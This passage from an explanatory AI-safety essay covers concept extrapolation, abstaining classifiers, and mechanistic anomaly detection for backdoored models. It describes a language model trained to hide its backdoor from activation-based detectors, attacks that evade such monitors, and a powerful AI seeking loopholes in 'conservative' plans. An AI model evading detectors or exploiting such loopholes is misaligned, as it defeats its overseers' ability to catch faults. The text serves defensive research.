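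Several commenters objected to the repetition. One pointed out that a set can keep growing without covering everything. If each round only teaches a text classifier to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text, the classifier will label new texts correctly in every round but never learn anything else. Flint agreed that the guarantee might have to cover a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round. If that share were 10 percent, less than 1 percent of the cases would be left after 44 rounds.

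Another commenter objected to the assumption that the classifier makes no errors. A machine with 20 switches has about a million possible states. If half of them are safe, and each round adds one state and is wrong once in 1,024 times, the chance of reaching the end without an error is about one in 10^222. Flint accepted that the safety guarantee probably needs to be weaker. He suggested combining classifiers that use different sensors, but their errors may not be independent.

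Others argued that repetition can't create information, because a classifier that labels new examples for itself learns nothing that the original examples didn't already imply. Flint agreed with this too, and said the whole argument was meant to show that something must be wrong with the two guarantees. How much the original examples imply remains an open question. A commenter proposed a shorter argument, that two concepts can fit the same labels and disagree about a new case, so a safe algorithm has to block that case. Flint replied that by this reasoning nobody could teach a machine to tell cats from dogs. His reply also applies to the poison filter. Because two rules fit its 5,000 labels, the filter could misjudge the sweetener, but that doesn't mean it will.

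The most damaging objection is that the set of cases changes during the argument. It first includes only cases in which the question has an objective answer, but later also includes cases like the foreign pilot, in which people have to decide what the question means. If such cases belong in the set from the start, assuming that the algorithm always works means assuming that it knows people's values. If they don't, the fixed point contains only facts, and there are no values whose origin needs explaining. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a filter needs human values to recognize the sweetener, which causes a disease that everyone wants to avoid. It is stronger for the contentment drug, because people would have to decide what "poison" should mean.

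### How people extend a concept

Miles makes this last point in a separate post. When people face a sufficiently new situation, they change their concepts, and how they change them depends on their values. A system trained only on examples of factual questions can't predict what people's concepts will become, even if it has learned their present concepts perfectly.

The history of physics suggests that a concept doesn't always extend to new situations in only one way. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, calls the breakdown of the ideas behind a goal "model splintering" and their repair "concept extrapolation". Extrapolation is sometimes easy, since a car in a new colour is obviously still a car. Energy meant something different after the theory of relativity, but the old concept had only one real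 successor. Temperature had at least two, since physicists now define it through energy and entropy, while "it feels hot today" belongs to the study of the senses.

Armstrong's example is an AI that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". Once the AI can change the words, it produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Expression and text had always matched, so its examples didn't distinguish which one mattered. Armstrong wants the AI to detect when the two no longer match and to propose several versions of its goal.

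Which versions are worth proposing depends on the data the AI later receives. In a simpler test, each picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use any curve in either digit. If the network later receives unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can narrow the useful choice to top or bottom, but a person still has to say which is meant.

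This partly answers Miles, because the system doesn't have to contain people's values if it can get them from people when necessary. With the contentment drug, a filter could offer the agency one concept of poison that includes loss of ambition and one that doesn't. But it can only do this if it has detected that the concepts differ. In the sweetener's case, "attacks the heart, lungs or liver" and "makes people ill" would appear to give the same classification until the first cases of dementia, ten years later.

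Armstrong also believes that the right extension is often fairly easy to find. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the concept that best fits its examples is "videos like these". But "people who are actually happy" is a simple idea for any system with a good model of the world, and it fits far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Developers would then have to rule out "videos like these", much as ARC wants to rule out the human simulator. Armstrong says he hasn't proved this, and that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, so he regards it as mainly a question for experiments.

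### Detecting that a concept is missing

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether a system can notice that its concepts no longer fit together. It gives the example of a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The navigator can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

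The test compares the concepts that people have given a model with features that an automatic method finds in a neural network's internal activity. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, positive if they tend to go together and negative if they oppose each other. Let S₁ and S₂ be the similarities between each of them and a machine-found feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂).

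For the diver, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive. Parisini and colleagues use a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the network's prediction. In 50 simulations of each kind of world, they found more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one with this measure (p = 0.005), while an unweighted measure did not clearly separate the two (p = 0.12).

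They also tested the method on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photos. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the model lacked the third (p = 0.0488). The p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten overlapping selections of the same data. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and had chosen groups of three concepts that they expected to conflict, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find a concept that nobody has thought of.

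Such a test might help a poison filter in some cases. Ordinary substances that damage cells tend to shorten life, but some cancer drugs damage cells and prolong life. That conflict could reveal that the filter lacks the concept of a tumour. The sweetener might not cause any conflict. If its build-up in the brain is unrelated to everything the filter measures, the filter's concepts would remain consistent and it would still label the sweetener safe.

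## Can a defender make up for an imprecise concept by rejecting whatever is unfamiliar?

A poison filter that doesn't classify the sweetener as dangerous could still hold it back because it is new. To do this, the defender treats something as safe only if it closely resembles things people already know to be safe, and holds back the rest. This may be the defender's best remaining option, because nobody has to foresee how the next danger will work.

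### Narrow concepts

Arbital calls a learned concept conservative if it is simple and accepts as few instances as possible. Given 3, 5, 13 and 19 in the earlier number example, a conservative procedure learns "odd numbers from 3 to 19" instead of "all odd numbers".

Suppose the numbers stand for inputs to a threat classifier, and the truly safe ones are the primes from 3 to 19. The broad rule lets through infinitely many threats, while the conservative rule lets through only two, 9 and 15. Accepting only the four approved numbers would let through no threats, but it would raise false alarms on 7, 11 and 17.

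Arbital applies the idea to an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. Adding poisoned burritos to the negative examples may not be enough, because an AI that has learned to avoid botulinum toxin may still use ricin, and one that has learned about both may still use radioactive iodine. If the concept is conservative, the designers don't have to think of every poison, as long as their positive examples happen to contain none.

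This works only if the system compares the right things. Two burritos can look identical in a photo when only one is poisonous, so Arbital says the concept should cover the burritos themselves, not their images. A filter that compares molecules might hold back the sweetener because it is unlike anything people have eaten for decades, while a filter that compares only effects on the heart, lungs and liver in the first week would rate it as familiar as sugar. The defender therefore has to know which kinds of difference might matter. That is much less than a full account of what makes a substance dangerous, but it is still part of the ontology identification problem, which, according to premise 4, a classifier avoids.

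Agents can be conservative too. An agent asked for a burrito can buy ingredients and cook them instead of building one with nanomachines. If no familiar method will do, it can flag the unfamiliar step and ask a person to check it. So being conservative doesn't favour classifiers, and it often hinders an agent less, because an agent can choose which cases to face.

### A guarantee for classifiers that can abstain

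Holding back an input instead of labelling it is called abstention. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a classifier that can abstain can limit its errors even if an adversary may send it anything at all. Their setting works as follows:

1. The classifier learns a rule from n labelled examples, all from one source.
2. The adversary, who knows the rule and the learning method, takes n new inputs from the same source and replaces as many as it likes with inputs of its own.
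3. The classifier sees all n of the resulting inputs, without labels, and decides which ones to reject. It labels the rest with its rule.

Let d be the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules, which measures how flexible they are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels and the share of the original, ordinary inputs that it would reject are both at most

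√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is √(d/n). For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is 1 percent, while the full formula gives about 6.5 percent. Without an adversary, the corresponding rough error for ordinary learning is d/n, or 0.01 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some sets of rules no method can do better than a constant times √(d/n), so the gap is unavoidable.

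The classifier must be able to abstain, or it would have to guess about inputs unlike any in its training. It also needs to see the unlabelled inputs together, because an adversary could find one error close to the training examples and submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the attack is suspicious only because the copies form a dense cluster.

The method looks for a second rule that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two rules disagree, then looks for another such rule. It stops when no candidate's disagreements with the first rule, on inputs not yet rejected, make up more than a share ε of all the new inputs. The correct rule is one of the candidates, agrees with all the training labels, and disagrees with the first rule wherever the first rule is wrong. So when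 the method stops, the first rule's errors on the inputs it has not rejected make up at most a share ε of all the new inputs.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The method never rejects a training example, which makes it unlikely to reject many other inputs from the same source. Each round rejects at most roughly a share d/n of the ordinary inputs, so all the rounds together reject at most about d/(nε). This limit equals ε when ε is √(d/n). A defender can also reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. In the example with a million inputs, reducing mislabelled inputs to 0.1 percent would raise the limit on rejected ordinary inputs to about 10 percent, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

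The proof assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates. If every candidate rule for poison mentions only the heart, lungs and liver, none of them classifies the sweetener as a poison. The rules then don't disagree about it, so nothing causes the filter to reject it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if even the best candidate is wrong about a share η of the inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5 percent when η is 1 percent. The theorem therefore requires terms that can express what a threat is, though nobody has to know the correct rule in advance. It also assumes that the correct labels stay the same, which might not hold for the contentment drug if doctors later changed their minds about what "poison" means.

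Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the share of errors. An error rate of 1 percent on a million inputs allows 10,000 mistakes. That may be enough against spam, but an adversary with a catastrophic input needs only one mistake. The sweetener could get through in the same way, even if the candidate rules disagreed about it. One substance in a million is far below the share ε, so the method would stop without rejecting it.

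Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, their adversary found one example that a classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel slightly changed. An existing abstaining classifier, which processes each input independently of the others, had an error rate of 77 percent on this test, compared with less than 1 percent on a test that mixed in capital letters, which were absent from its training data. With a suitable threshold, the new method made few errors and few wrongful rejections on both tests.

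A defender can't always wait for a batch of inputs. A website that has to show images immediately could run the method every night and remove offensive ones the next day. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, where noticing a cluster of strange cases afterwards would still have been valuable. But the delay makes the method useless against a threat that does all its harm on arrival.

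### Did the model reach its answer for the usual reason?

Anomaly detection needs no list of candidate rules. The detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the trusted inputs and Σ describes how they vary. It measures how far an input x is from the average, counting a deviation as large if trusted inputs rarely vary in that direction.

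However, rejecting whatever is unfamiliar would miss harmful inputs that look ordinary and block harmless ones that look strange. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore proposed *mechanistic* anomaly detection, which checks whether a model produced its output for the usual reason. In ARC's SmartVault example, the predicted video usually shows an unchanging diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but this explanation no longer applies. ARC suggests that a robber's action plausibly isn't stealing if it leaves the diamond on camera for the usual reason.

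Rejecting whatever is unfamiliar is the most direct way to try to defend premise 4, because the detector would need no definition of theft. But the detector would still flag harmless changes. If the owner locks the diamond in a safe and leaves a replica on display, the usual explanation fails just as it does in a robbery.

Researchers often test such detectors on backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when a defender can tell whether an input is the trigger. The attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger while changing the model's answers on at most a share ε of inputs. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of being wrong is at most roughly d · ε, where d is again the VC dimension. With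 realistic computing power, no defense works for every program of moderate size if certain standard kinds of cryptography are possible. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, the defender can succeed in the time it takes to run the tree once, if all inputs are equally likely.

Experiments have had mixed results. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used models that answer correctly when the question mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They fitted a detector to easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether it could distinguish hard questions that mentioned Bob from hard ones that mentioned Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that a detector could succeed by detecting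 only the name. They used 16 names for each role and tested the detector on names that had not been used to fit it. On most tasks this made detection harder.

Johnston and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On arithmetic, their detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the operation and the model. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, they averaged 0.49 with one model and 0.53 with the other. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 with one model and 0.49 with the other, although both models had learned the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but was not ready for high-stakes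 ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a different method. The method repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters and records how the model's errors on each input rise and fall. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two inputs, its errors on them should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if the errors on it don't move with those on any trusted input.

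For image models, Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 1 if a defense stops the backdoor without losing any accuracy, and 0.5 if it achieves nothing. When the attacker corrupted 5 percent of the training data, their method averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of attack and four collections of images, and the best earlier defense averaged 0.83. With 0.1 percent corrupted, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from weaker attacks, since the score can't rise much above 0.5 if a backdoor seldom works even without a defense. They also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a defender who has never seen the attack could not do.

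On language models, the new method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One model had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity. Four such detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on that model. The new method scored 1.00, but the model had not been trained to fool the new method.

Both teams found that detectors worked better when given all the unlabelled test inputs together, as one would expect from the theorem on abstention. With 5 percent of the training data corrupted, giving detectors the inputs together raised the average score for image models from 0.93 to 0.97.

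These experiments detect planted faults, and ARC's original aim is still far off. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He calls it an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly on hold, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

### What false alarms cost

Rejecting the unfamiliar is expensive when threats are rare. Suppose one input in a million is a threat, and a detector catches 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of safe inputs. In a million inputs, it raises on average

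- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms, and
- 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

So there are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Catching every threat would hardly change this ratio. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only one safe input in a million. Keenan and colleagues mention 5 percent as an example of a false alarm rate a user might choose. At that rate, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each true one.

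If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, finding one threat takes about 83 hours. A service with 100 million inputs a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Blocking flagged inputs without checking them would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave about one false alarm for each true alarm. But their mistakes may well not be independent, because something new and harmless can look strange to both. Johnston and colleagues found that most of their detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and that simply combining two less similar kinds did not improve the results.

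A food safety agency that receives 50 new substances a year can hold back all of them until someone has tested them, because it has few to check and people can usually wait for a new sweetener. A hospital can't treat unfamiliar prescriptions this way in an emergency, because the patient may die while the pharmacist checks. The Alignment Research Center raises a similar problem for AI systems. If a detector flags a system's reasoning as abnormal, operators can normally shut the system down and retrain it. But sometimes even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody may be able to judge whether the flagged behavior was bad.

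Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can also harm some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may abstain more often for groups that are rare in its training data, and that withholding a correct label can be as harmful as giving a wrong one. In such cases, they advise collecting more representative data or not using machine learning at all.

### Loopholes in "familiar"

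An adversary can also search for threats that look familiar. A narrower definition of "safe" leaves fewer of these, but the adversary still picks the worst of them. If "safe" is defined as "odd numbers from 3 to 19", the adversary can no longer send 21 but can still send 9.

Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and a colleague got past all ten methods they examined for detecting manipulated images. Keenan and colleagues warn that attackers can craft inputs that cause harmful behavior while the model's internal activity looks normal. They recommend their own method as an addition to detectors that read this activity, partly because their method needs much more computation.

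Arbital gives the same warning about agents. If a powerful AI may use only conservative plans, its search may find any loophole in "conservative". The idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but even a narrow concept could include a few dangerous instances, and a strong search would tend to find them. Arbital suggests treating an otherwise familiar plan as unfamiliar if no other familiar plan has some special property that the search is looking for. This could rule out too much, because being chosen by the AI already makes a plan special in one way.
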